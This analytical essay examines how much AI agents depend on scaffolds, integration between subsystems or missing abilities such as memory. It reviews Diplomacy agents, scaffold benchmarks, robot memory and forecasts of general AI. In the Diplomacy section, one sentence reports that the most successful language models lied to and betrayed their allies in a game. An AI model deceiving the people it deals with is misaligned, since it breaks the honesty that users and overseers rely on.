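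A third commenter doubted that the modules mattered much, noting that the elaborate filters blocked only a small share of messages. The commenter attributed Cicero's success to large amounts of data and computing power, and expected larger, simpler systems to soon make most of the hand-built parts unnecessary.

Marcus and Davis give the best account of how Meta built Cicero. Engineers had to join the language model to the planner by designing the intents and training models to read and write them. The language model didn't work out how to use the planner on its own. SayCan is a better example of a language model joining subsystems, because its model could choose among a robot's skills without training on the robot. But the third commenter's prediction was about later systems, so the way Meta built Cicero could not settle it.

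### Diplomacy with a lighter scaffold

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) got ordinary language models to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without extra training. The software described the board in text, listed every legal move, and kept a private diary and a record of relationships for each player. It also passed messages between players and asked again if a model gave an invalid answer. Each player's model did both the talking and the planning, so the system didn't need intents to connect them.

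Larger models generally did better, even with simple instructions, but a model with only 24 billion weights could still finish a game. This partly confirms the third commenter's prediction. It also makes the 1400 map less of a problem, because a team could describe a new map in the prompt instead of waiting for people to play thousands of games on it, though the researchers did not try this.

The researchers still did a lot by hand. They repeatedly revised how they described the board, and the software calculated facts such as the shortest path to the nearest enemy. Small models were too passive, so the team rewrote the instructions to push them to attack. This raised one small model's wins as France from three in ten games to nine. Although the prompt listed the legal moves, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders.

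Nobody has shown that this simple design matches Cicero. The main test had no human players, and all six opponents were copies of a small language model. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) pitted leading models against each other, also without human players, and the most successful models lied and betrayed their allies.

Training can still help. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically for a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. The model scored an average of 23.0% against a group of opponents that included Cicero's planner, with the search step switched off for all of them. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that language models negotiated differently from people, and that training on human games narrowed the difference.

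### What a scaffold does today

Most current agents run in a loop. The scaffold, which many of the studies below call a harness, gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs text that specifies a tool call, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit.

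Engineers still choose the tools for this loop, write the instructions, decide which actions need a person's permission, and handle crashes. Long tasks also produce more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold has to drop or summarize some of it, which can affect what information remains available to the model.

In 2023, HuggingGPT got ChatGPT to use tools by putting descriptions and examples in the prompt. Developers now also train models to use tools through reinforcement learning. For example, they have a model repair broken programs and reward the attempts that pass a set of tests. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3, released in April 2025, when to use a tool as well as how.

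Each view was partly right. Developers found that prompting wasn't enough and that they had to train models to use tools. But they don't have to train the model again for each tool. Once a model has learned to read a tool's description, request the tool and respond to errors, it can often use a tool that did not exist during its training, because the written description supplies the details specific to that tool.

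The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, makes those descriptions easier to share. The owner of a tool runs a small program called a server. When an application connects, the server sends each tool's name, required inputs and a description in ordinary language. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The application then sends the request to the server and returns the answer to the model. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in 2025.

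The protocol standardizes how a request travels, but not what it means. A kitchen robot's server could offer a tool called "reach" with one input, "distance". If the description doesn't say that the distance is in centimetres, a model could follow the protocol perfectly and still knock over the tomato. The protocol is therefore a hand-written interface that contains a language interface. It is useful because a general model can interpret the descriptions, but people had to agree on the standard, and someone has to create each server.

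*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project that shows how much of this work remains. The goal was to run any agent on any of more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks one pair at a time would take 1,760 links, while connecting each agent and benchmark to a shared system called Harbor takes 102. A central general model reduces the number of links in the same way.

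Shi and colleagues list about 80 people who contributed adapters, and reviewers left more than 10,000 comments on the code. Mistakes still got through. For example, one adapter never triggered the simulated events that four of its tasks depended on, so every agent ran out of time on those tasks, however capable it was. The adapters required a lot of engineering, although it was the ordinary kind that the general-model view predicts.

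### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

Researchers can test how much scaffolds matter by changing either the scaffold or the model while keeping the other fixed. Several teams have done this recently, with very different results.

Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks. They ran each model with the scaffold its developer had made for it and with Terminus-2, a simple scaffold from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) combined ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026) reports a smaller set of swaps on scientific problems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents.

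The most striking results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games whose rules and goal an agent has to discover by playing. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Agentpedia gives a similar pair of scores for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Noqta reports how two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus compared on the official leaderboard.

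| Comparison | Effect of changing the scaffold | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 9 points between the best and worst scaffolds | 45 points between the best and worst models |
| Yao and colleagues | 5 to 10 points for nine models, 39 for the tenth | 11 to 15 points within each of the five best scaffolds |
| *DeltaScience* | 11 points | 5 to 6 points |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, nearly 48 for o4-mini | Much less than this within either scaffold |
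| ARC-AGI-3 | 37 points for GPT-6 Astra, 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Shi and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-5-nano, which is very small, to some of the best of early 2026, so the model was bound to make a large difference. *DeltaScience* swapped models of more similar ability. No single number can therefore measure how important scaffolds are compared with models.

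The quality of the worst scaffold also matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found almost no difference between scaffolds that were all reasonably good. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with two commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had designed for their own models. The comparison used a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

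To check whether the differences could be chance, the researcher repeatedly drew random samples from the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat a very simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed its result.

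*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that Claude Code and Codex nevertheless produced much of the recent progress in what people could do with AI. Both claims could be true, because METR's tasks involve no human help, whereas people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking and correcting the work. A scaffold can make that collaboration much easier without making the model better at working alone.

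### Why two settings tripled a score

The changes behind the ARC-AGI-3 results were small, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem that models still need a lot of hand engineering. The original scaffold kept a record of GPT-5.6 Sol's moves but discarded its reasoning after each one. The model could see that it had moved a block, for example, but not what it had been trying to find out. When the conversation became too long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages, which could contain what the model had learned about the rules.

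OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes two changes, keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Neither change gave the model any information about the games.

The scoring formula exaggerates such improvements. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), the score for each level is

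min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

If people need 10 actions and an agent needs 20, the agent scores (10/20)² = 25%. Halving its actions would raise its score to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or from being very efficient on some levels and failing others. The score alone therefore doesn't show how much the scaffold changed what the model could do.

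ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, now reports results with two general scaffolds. One, called Standard, carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with this second scaffold. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, reports a similar result for Opus 5 with a general-purpose scaffold that software developers already use. Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the official leaderboard, though the two scores may not cover the same games.

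ARC Prize keeps scaffolds with strategies for these games off its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that engineers can raise a score by writing in enough instructions, but the score would then measure the engineers' intelligence instead of the model's. By late 2026, the best models could complete the games without that kind of help, though they did need a scaffold that didn't discard their work.

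### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct test. For each of their ten models, they measured how much its average score varied across the seven scaffolds. Higher-scoring models varied less, with a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was still −0.67 after they removed Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that scored 65.1 with one scaffold and 25.9 with another.

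*AutoLab* (2026) offers some evidence, from longer research and engineering tasks, that more capable models need less scaffolding. With a deliberately light scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 0.50, while three other models fell to between 0.21 and 0.27. More elaborate scaffolds helped weaker models keep working and could make up for much of their disadvantage. But GPT-5.4's score may reflect how well it follows instructions rather than its overall ability, and one model is not enough to establish a trend.

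These comparisons cover different models at about the same time, so they don't track models as they improve. Stronger models were also sensitive to the scaffold when a task had to be completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Yao and colleagues' test. Its average varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full differed by nine percentage points.

In one task, an agent had to collect application documents. An applicant had sent a new résumé and an earlier declaration that was still valid. With one scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna, another model from the same family, downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It then checked the files it had produced and found no problem because they were consistent. With another scaffold, it did this part correctly. A scaffold that compared the finished work with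 the original request might have caught the mistake, so engineers can still help by deciding what to check.

A model did not always score best with its own developer's scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 with OpenAI's Codex but 73.1 with OpenClaw, an independent scaffold. No scaffold was best for all ten models. These results make it harder to argue that a developer has to train a model and its scaffold together, although a model can still work poorly with a particular scaffold, as Qwen did.

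The evidence supports a limited version of the general-model view. Strong models can work well in simple, general scaffolds, so engineers don't need to write out as many strategies for each task. But a poor scaffold can still waste much of a strong model's ability, and engineers still have to find out which details of the scaffold matter.

### Joining several general models

If a general model is easy to connect to other parts, connecting several general models should be easiest of all, because each can read what the others write without a special format. Teams should then do better than single agents on most difficult tasks, unless the extra agents have nothing useful to add.

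METR's tests compared Claude Code, which can start additional agents to search through files or plan the next steps, with a simple loop that uses one agent throughout. The two performed almost equally with Opus 4.5. This suggests that being able to start more agents added little on these tasks, though Claude Code also differed from the loop in other ways, such as having longer instructions.

At each step in METR's other scaffold, Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy, several agents propose actions, and several others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with the simple loop, but Opus 4.5 did better with the loop. METR doesn't give the size of either difference, so they could be small.

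Moonshot's team of agents for Kimi K2.5 beat a single agent on broad searches. But such searches divide easily into separate parts, and Moonshot had to train the model that assigned the work. If agents needed only a shared language to cooperate well, that training should have made little difference.

In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers still don't know how best to combine many language models. Developers often rely on intuition because there are too many possible arrangements to test them all. Liu and colleagues recommend borrowing designs from psychology and older AI research. One example, which did well on planning puzzles, is based on theories of the brain's prefrontal cortex and has separate modules for dividing up a task, proposing actions, spotting errors, predicting results,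 evaluating them and coordinating the other modules.

In these systems, exchanging messages is easier than deciding which agent should do what, what each one should know and whose judgement should prevail. Pilot's Associate had the same problem in the 1980s, when its planners exchanged messages correctly but gave conflicting advice. General models can discuss such conflicts in ordinary language, but someone still has to decide when they should do so.

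### Letting a model write the connecting code

Engineers may be able to hand some of this work to the models. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write complete scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. Each model tried its scaffold on five practice games and then revised the whole program twice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games.

Across 27 of these attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Some models could therefore build the connecting software themselves, but the models were less reliable at improving it. A new version could do worse on unfamiliar games or lose an ability that the old one had. The process became more dependable when the researchers went back and chose the version with the best practice score from each attempt. The average improvement on the test games was then 4.5 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 8.7.

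*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports more encouraging results on the same benchmark, with clear benefits when a system could keep revising its scaffold, including its tools and stored skills, as it played.

In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI could connect software to a physical machine. Eight employees with no robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. According to *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025), the team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other.

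Much of the work was integration. The teams had to get data from the robot's camera and laser scanner, write a program to steer it, track its position and detect the ball. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1 on these tasks without human help before the experiment, it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the tasks less than a year later with Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved commands, but didn't help with the programming.

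| | Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | Lines of code written in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three attempts | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

This is strong evidence that general progress can make some integration much easier. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics skills, and much of the code worked the first time. But the people were beginners, and an experienced roboticist would probably have narrowed the gap. The robot was also a commercial product that could already walk, so Claude only had to connect to it and send it commands.

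Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and into position to push it home, but controlled the push poorly. A program that pushes the ball well has to detect when it rolls off course, work out how the last movement caused that, and adjust the next one. People learned to do this with a hand-held controller after some practice, but neither of the original teams managed to program the robot to do it autonomously.

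The failure was in the fast link between seeing and moving, as the learned-connection view would predict. But a researcher with more experience in robotics later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so an engineer could build this link by hand. Opus 4.7 was not yet a good enough engineer to do the same. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably succeed with more time and a better scaffold.

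## Whether missing abilities or missing connections hold AI back: the example of memory

According to a third view, the missing-abilities view, some parts of a general system do not exist yet, so integration is not the main obstacle.

People who think missing abilities hold AI back often name continual learning, hierarchical planning and world models. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after its release. Without it, a kitchen robot could cook a hundred dinners in the same kitchen and never improve. Hierarchical planning means planning at several levels at once, from the whole meal down to each knife stroke, and changing one level when another fails. A world model predicts what an action would do, for example, that a tomato will roll away if the robot tilts the chopping board.

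Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, built a whole design around these gaps in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, s₁. The actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model f predicts where each one leads:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A cost module scores how bad the predicted states are, and the actor revises its proposal to lower the total score. A short-term memory stores past and predicted states, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

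LeCun wanted gradients to pass through the links between modules so that the system could calculate how a small change to each action would affect the cost. He therefore agreed with the learned-connection view about what the links should be like, but expected the world model to be the main obstacle. He also left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals, which looks more like a problem of coordinating modules than of building one. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop world models.

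Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is less sure that anything fundamental is missing. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview from April 2026, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and said systems also had to become more consistent. He was confident that today's methods would be part of the final design. He saw about a 50-50 chance that general AI still needed one or two big ideas, rather than just scaling up existing techniques and improving them gradually.

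By October, Demis Hassabis expected general AI in 2028 or 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, but still lists continual learning and memory among the obstacles.

A list of the abilities AI lacks doesn't show which of them are missing components. Memory is a good test because engineers can add it either by attaching a separate component to a model, as Herd proposed, or by changing the model itself.

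### Three ways to remember

A kitchen assistant has to remember facts (one child cannot eat nuts), episodes (the hot back burner burned the sauce last Tuesday), and skills (how to slice a soft tomato without crushing it).

The most common approach is a searchable store of notes outside the model, like the one in Herd's hairbrush example. *Unifying Dynamic Tool Creation and Cross-Task Experience Sharing Through Cognitive Memory Architecture* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SMITH, a system that works this way. When SMITH completes a task, it saves a record of what it observed and did, condenses the record, and converts it into a vector m. When a new task arrives, SMITH converts the current situation into a vector q, then scores each record by multiplying the corresponding numbers in q and m and adding the results. It adds the few highest-scoring records to the model's input.

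Here is a small invented example. The assistant has to make a pasta sauce, with q = (0.8, 0.6).

| Record | Vector m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's burnt sauce | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| The child's nut allergy | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 |

A search for records that resemble the task can return ones that aren't useful and miss ones that are. Here, it returns the record of the burnt sauce but misses the one about the allergy, which matters far more if the sauce is pesto.

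Engineers can avoid the search by leaving everything in the model's input. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so it can pick out the allergy when the word "pesto" comes up. But n tokens require about n²/2 comparisons, or 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. Hassabis compared this input to a person's working memory, which holds about seven digits, and called filling it with unimportant or wrong information "pretty brute force". A million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of video if the system records every frame naively. At that rate, a month of video at 16 hours a day would take 1.44 billion tokens. The input is also lost when the run ends, unless the software saves it elsewhere.

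The remaining approach is to update the weights after the model's release. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by freezing a large matrix W and adding the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 weights. Software turns the assistant's experience into training examples and trains B and A on them. The TMEM system in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) does this several times within an episode, each time starting from the B that the last update produced.

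### Why new learning can erase old learning

A well-known danger of changing a model's weights is that learning something new can disrupt what it learned before. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is zero, the gradient for w₂ is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model now gives the right answer for (1, 0), but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 3 + 1 = 4.

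The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 fit both examples. Training on the new example alone could never reach them, but mixing the old example back in would. Hassabis pointed out that DeepMind's 2013 Atari player used this method, called replay, which was borrowed from how the brain replays important episodes during sleep. But replay needs a store of old examples, so a system that learns by changing its weights may still need an attached memory.

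Large models have the same problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that continued training on new instructions can damage a model's knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that even a successful correction to one fact can weaken unrelated abilities. To limit the damage, researchers have tried training separate LoRA add-ons for successive lessons, according to *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026).

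| | Fact | Episode | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched notes | Kept word for word, if the search finds it | Kept in as much detail as the software saved | Kept only as instructions, examples or code |
| Longer input | Kept until the input fills up or the run ends | Kept in full for the same time | Examples can guide the model while they remain |
| Updated weights | Available without a search, but wording may change | Details tend to blur into general lessons | Can change how the system acts |

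*How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) explains that a store returns the original text, while a model has to reconstruct it from its weights and often gets the wording slightly wrong. Such an error could be dangerous if the text records an allergy. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can easily find or delete a particular fact, such as a user's birthday, once it is in the weights. Most deployed agents therefore use stores that people can inspect. The case for weights is stronger for skills, because a written description of how to slice a tomato leaves out most of what the arm has to do.

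### Attached memory compared with changed weights

The evidence so far favours attached memory for keeping track of events. *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Fan and colleagues, which tested how well language models remember events over a long series of interactions. Methods that left the weights unchanged did better than those that updated them, and forgetting grew worse as the interactions went on. But the benchmark tested recall, where attached memory has an obvious advantage, so it provides little evidence about skills.

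Attached memory has also produced good results on practical tasks, though it is hard to tell how much the memory contributed. On 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires research and tool use, SMITH scored 81.8%. Memento, which also reuses past experience, scored 70.9%, and Alita, which builds its own tools but does not systematically reuse what it has learned, scored 75.2%. But SMITH made three attempts at each question and had another model judge them, and its developers gave it some hand-made tools. On the hardest questions, SMITH scored 61.5%, below Alita's 65.4%.

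*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) combines the two approaches in a way that helps locate the problem. The system stored lessons from earlier problems as separate LoRA add-ons, each with about 40 million trained weights in the version for Alibaba's Qwen model. A search chose which add-on to load for each new problem. This did not improve performance on a set of competition maths questions.

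Three add-ons accounted for about 72% of the choices. When the researchers tested each one separately, the most popular (36%) made no difference to the model's results, the next (23%) improved a single answer, and the third (13%) made the results worse. The search kept choosing lessons that did not carry over to other problems. Although these lessons were stored in weights, a large part of the failure was in the link between the store and the task, much as it was when the search missed the nut allergy.

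### A robot that chooses what to remember

Most vision-language-action models use only the current camera images, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*. A robot with such a model may see the ketchup in a bin and have no record of it a minute later.

*MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm with a memory made of selected camera frames. Its planner, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights, receives the last eight frames and up to eight older ones it has saved. About once a second, it writes an instruction, such as "look in left bin", and marks any recent frames worth saving. A separate movement model, π0.5, carries out the instruction.

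The planner often nominates several frames of the same moment, so a simple procedure groups nominations no more than five frames apart and keeps the middle one from each group. If the planner nominates frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the groups are {1, 3, 3, 4} and {10}, and the robot keeps frames 3 and 10.

The researchers tested the system 20 times on each of three tasks. The robot had to find three objects hidden in bins, put exact numbers of scoops of two foods into bowls, and clear, dust and refill two shelves. They used the same movement model throughout and changed what the planner received:

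| Planner | Objects found, out of 60 | Wrong scoops in total | Shelf steps completed, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 32 | 61 | 21 |
| Last 8 frames | 38 | 26 | 51 |
| Last 32 frames | 47 | 12 | 46 |
| Last 8 frames and notes in words | 40 | 10 | 49 |
| MemER, last 8 frames and selected frames | 59 | 1 | 77 |
| MemER with notes in words added | 59 | 13 | 75 |
| A person giving the instructions | 58 | 0 | 73 |

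Selecting frames worked much better than extending the input. The 32-frame version covered only about 16 seconds, took a second to process, and did slightly worse on the shelves than the 8-frame version. MemER did about as well as a person giving the instructions, so most of its remaining failures came from the movement model.

Text notes did poorly, and adding them to the selected frames made the scooping worse. The notes contained only the planner's instructions, so they left out, for example, a toy the robot saw while looking for another. Better notes might have closed some of the gap, so this result is only weak evidence that language loses information. The planner also relied too heavily on its latest note when the arm froze or had to retry.

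The experiment also tested whether a general model can manage a memory without further training. Sridhar and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 the same frames and a list of possible instructions. Both took 10 to 15 seconds to respond, which was too slow for the real robot, so the researchers compared the models on recordings. On the object search, the trained planner chose the right instruction 80% of the time, GPT-5 15% and the Gemini model 21%. GPT-5 came closer on the shelves, with 67% against the trained planner's 87%. The general models did worse mainly because they nominated too many uninformative frames.

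So a much smaller model beat stronger ones because it had learned what to keep, which fits the learned-connection view. The planner needed only 50 demonstrations of each task, but people had to decide which frames were worth keeping and write a rule for each step, such as keeping the last frame after looking in a bin. The web lacks examples of this kind for memory. The general models were from 2025, and newer ones may choose better.

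MemER also had no way to discard frames it had chosen, which would become a problem over several hours. Like other systems that store images, it leaves the model to interpret old pictures. *ECoMEM* (2026) describes a system that instead saves structured records of objects, events and progress, each linked to the evidence for it. A trained reader converts the records into vectors and passes them directly to the movement model. Its developers had to train this new link as well as build a better store.

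### What a review of 42 agent systems found

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) searched for modern versions of the distinctive mechanisms of ten older architectures, including ACT-R and Soar. They examined eight general scaffolds and 42 more specialized systems published by 26 July 2026. They concluded that modern agents already have many of the individual mechanisms, and that the strongest remaining opportunities lie in "couplings among mechanisms".

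For each match, they recorded whether the modern system had borrowed the mechanism or arrived at something similar independently. They also scored how fully it worked, on a scale from D0 to D4. The examples here are illustrations for memory:

| Score | What the modern system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | A box marked "memory" in a diagram |
| D1 | An operation that software can call | A command to save a note |
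| D2 | Explicit records and components | Notes with dates and sources |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically carries out the step | A full input sets off a clean-up |
| D4 | Results that change later decisions | The system learns which notes are worth keeping |

The best modern match reached D3 or D4 for nine of the ten architectures. Memory scored D4. One system, CURATOR, decides which memories to keep by estimating how much each one helps, subtracting the harm it does and dividing by its size.

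ACT-R goes further by connecting several decisions. A memory's level of activity determines both the chance of retrieving it and how long retrieval takes, while a separate learned value affects which action the system chooses. Fan and Lan found no modern system that weighs a memory's accessibility, retrieval time, cost and usefulness for the next action under one rule. They listed this among six missing combinations. They then found that a system called GraSP had already achieved a different one, a way to choose, check and repair learned skills, which left five.

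The review is a useful survey of gaps, but it cannot show that missing connections matter more than missing mechanisms. A gap stayed on its final list only if modern systems already had every mechanism involved but lacked the combination, which ruled out any gap that required a mechanism nobody had built. The comparison also could not reveal an ability that all ten older architectures lacked, such as learning about the world from video.

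The scores are also provisional. One person assigned them, and nobody had yet checked whether a second person would agree, although Fan and Lan published their reasoning for each high score so that someone could. They recorded the best example they found for each mechanism, so the scores don't show how common each mechanism is. They also ran no experiments, so we don't know whether any of the five combinations would improve an agent. For example, a rule that ACT-R uses to reproduce human retrieval times may not help an agent working in a kitchen.

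Fan and Lan give a plausible reason why combinations of abilities lag behind the individual abilities. Developers build and test memory, scheduling and tool use separately, and a paper about memory can succeed by improving recall. Nobody has to show that the system would recall an allergy in time to stop the planner from choosing pesto.

### Whether memory is a part or a connection

For searched notes, the chance that a memory helps depends on three steps:

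P(helps) = P(saved) × P(found, if saved) × P(used well, if found)

With invented success rates of 0.95 for the store, 0.6 for the search and 0.7 for the remaining step, the chance that all three succeed is about 40%. A perfect store would raise it to 42%, while a perfect search would raise it to about 67%. The store is an ordinary database. If it already holds what the system needs, the remaining difficulty is in the links to and from it.

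*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* notes that standard tests measure whether a search found the right document, but not whether the agent used it correctly. Developers could find out which step failed by giving the model the right record. If the model then succeeds, the search was at fault, but if it still fails, a better search will not help. The survey also reports that training the search and the model together led to better use of memory than keeping the search frozen, which suggests that learning can improve the connection between them.

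Agents, then, already have memory for facts and episodes, but they often fail to save, find or use the right thing, so calling memory a missing part is misleading. The general-model view is reasonable here, because a better model could write more useful notes and search for nuts before choosing a recipe, even though GPT-5 did this kind of selection badly for a robot.

The missing-abilities view is more convincing about skills. An assistant with a robot arm can record every tomato it crushes and still keep crushing them, because the record does not change how the arm moves. It could write a better program for some movements, but for the rest it needs a way to change its weights from a few experiences without damaging what it already does well. Engineers cannot attach that method of learning to a finished model the way they attach a database.

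*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes practical systems that combine the approaches. They keep lasting records in a store and learn stable skills through weight updates. Such a system needs a way to choose which experiences to move from the store into the weights, and when. The brain faces a similar problem when it works new episodes into existing knowledge, which Hassabis studied for his doctorate. Solving this problem in AI would supply a missing ability and also connect two kinds of memory.

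## What each view implies for forecasts of general AI

Anyone who forecasts general AI as a set of parts has to estimate when each part will work well alone and how long engineers will take to join it to the rest. Two people who agree on the first estimate for every part can still differ by years on when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about how long the joining will take.

### How joining time changes the date

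Suppose general AI needs four parts, which mature at the start of 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2028. If separate teams can work on all the parts at once, the complete system arrives at

arrival = latest of (mᵢ + d)

where mᵢ is the date on which part i matures and d is the time needed to join it. If d is three months, the system is complete in April 2028. If d is two years, it is complete in January 2030.

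The 2030 date holds only if no team has to wait for another. If engineers have to join each part to a system that already contains the earlier ones, they have to finish each join before starting the next. Two-year joins would then end in 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2033. With three-month joins, the last would still end in April 2028, because each would be finished long before the next part matures.

| Time to join each part | Teams work in parallel | One part at a time |
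|---|---|---|
| Three months | April 2028 | April 2028 |
| Two years | January 2030 | January 2033 |
| Two years for the first part, then half as long each time | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| Two years for the first part, but only the engineering half shrinks | February 2029 | November 2030 |
| No joining, because a unified model arrives | 2027 | 2027 |

The two rows with shrinking times assume that AI helps with the joins. In one, AI tools halve the total time with each new part, so the joins take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. In the other, the first join takes a year of engineering and a year of recording robots, and AI halves only the engineering time with each later join, so the joins take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months.

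On the general-model view, the date of general AI depends almost entirely on whichever ability is furthest behind, so forecasters should mostly study that ability. The learned-connection view allows for 2027 if a unified model succeeds, and for 2030 or 2033 if it doesn't. People who hold that view should therefore give a wider range of dates, not just a later date.

It is hard to estimate how long joining subsystems takes in practice. In a later forum discussion, Herd wrote that he expected AI that learns on its own within five years. Another participant replied that making a prototype dependable often takes years or decades, and that systems with more interacting parts are harder to test and train. About two years passed between a 2022 paper on step-by-step prompting and o1, while driverless cars were still limited almost two decades after DARPA's 2007 race. Herd accepted the point about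 interacting parts, but thought that an agent able to direct its own learning could compensate for the added difficulty.

The gap between those examples fits the earlier argument about scarce data. But neither example clearly shows how long it takes to join subsystems, because o1 is a single model and the car companies also had to show that their cars were safe.

### A sudden jump or a gradual rise

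Three parts can form seven combinations of one or more, and four parts can form 15 (2⁴ − 1). The eight new combinations are the last part alone and the last part with each of the earlier seven. If each combination makes a similar number of tasks possible, more than half of the tasks the finished system can do depend on the last part.

If integration is easy, all eight combinations become available within about three months, so people would see a jump in ability. If integration is slow, engineers might get a new memory to work with planning in the first year and with movement in the second. People would see many intermediate versions, and ability would appear to rise gradually even though the memory arrived all at once.

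This contrast holds only if parts arrive finished. Agents' memory has improved in stages since 2023, and if the last part also improves in stages, easy integration will let each small improvement improve the whole system a little, without any jump. Herd himself expected fairly gradual progress. He thought AI might take as long as three years to go from being able to learn anything to doing substantial work, unless there were breakthroughs in learning and memory.

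### The risk of stopping just short

Helm-Burger argued that no project can keep the world safe by leaving a part out of its system. His argument depends on how quickly someone else could add the missing part. He expected a nearly complete system to help a wide range of people add it.

In the timeline above, a cautious company might stop at the end of 2027 with three parts joined. If another group publishes the fourth part in January 2028, anyone with access to all four parts could have a complete system by April. If joining takes two years, governments and companies would have until 2030 to respond.

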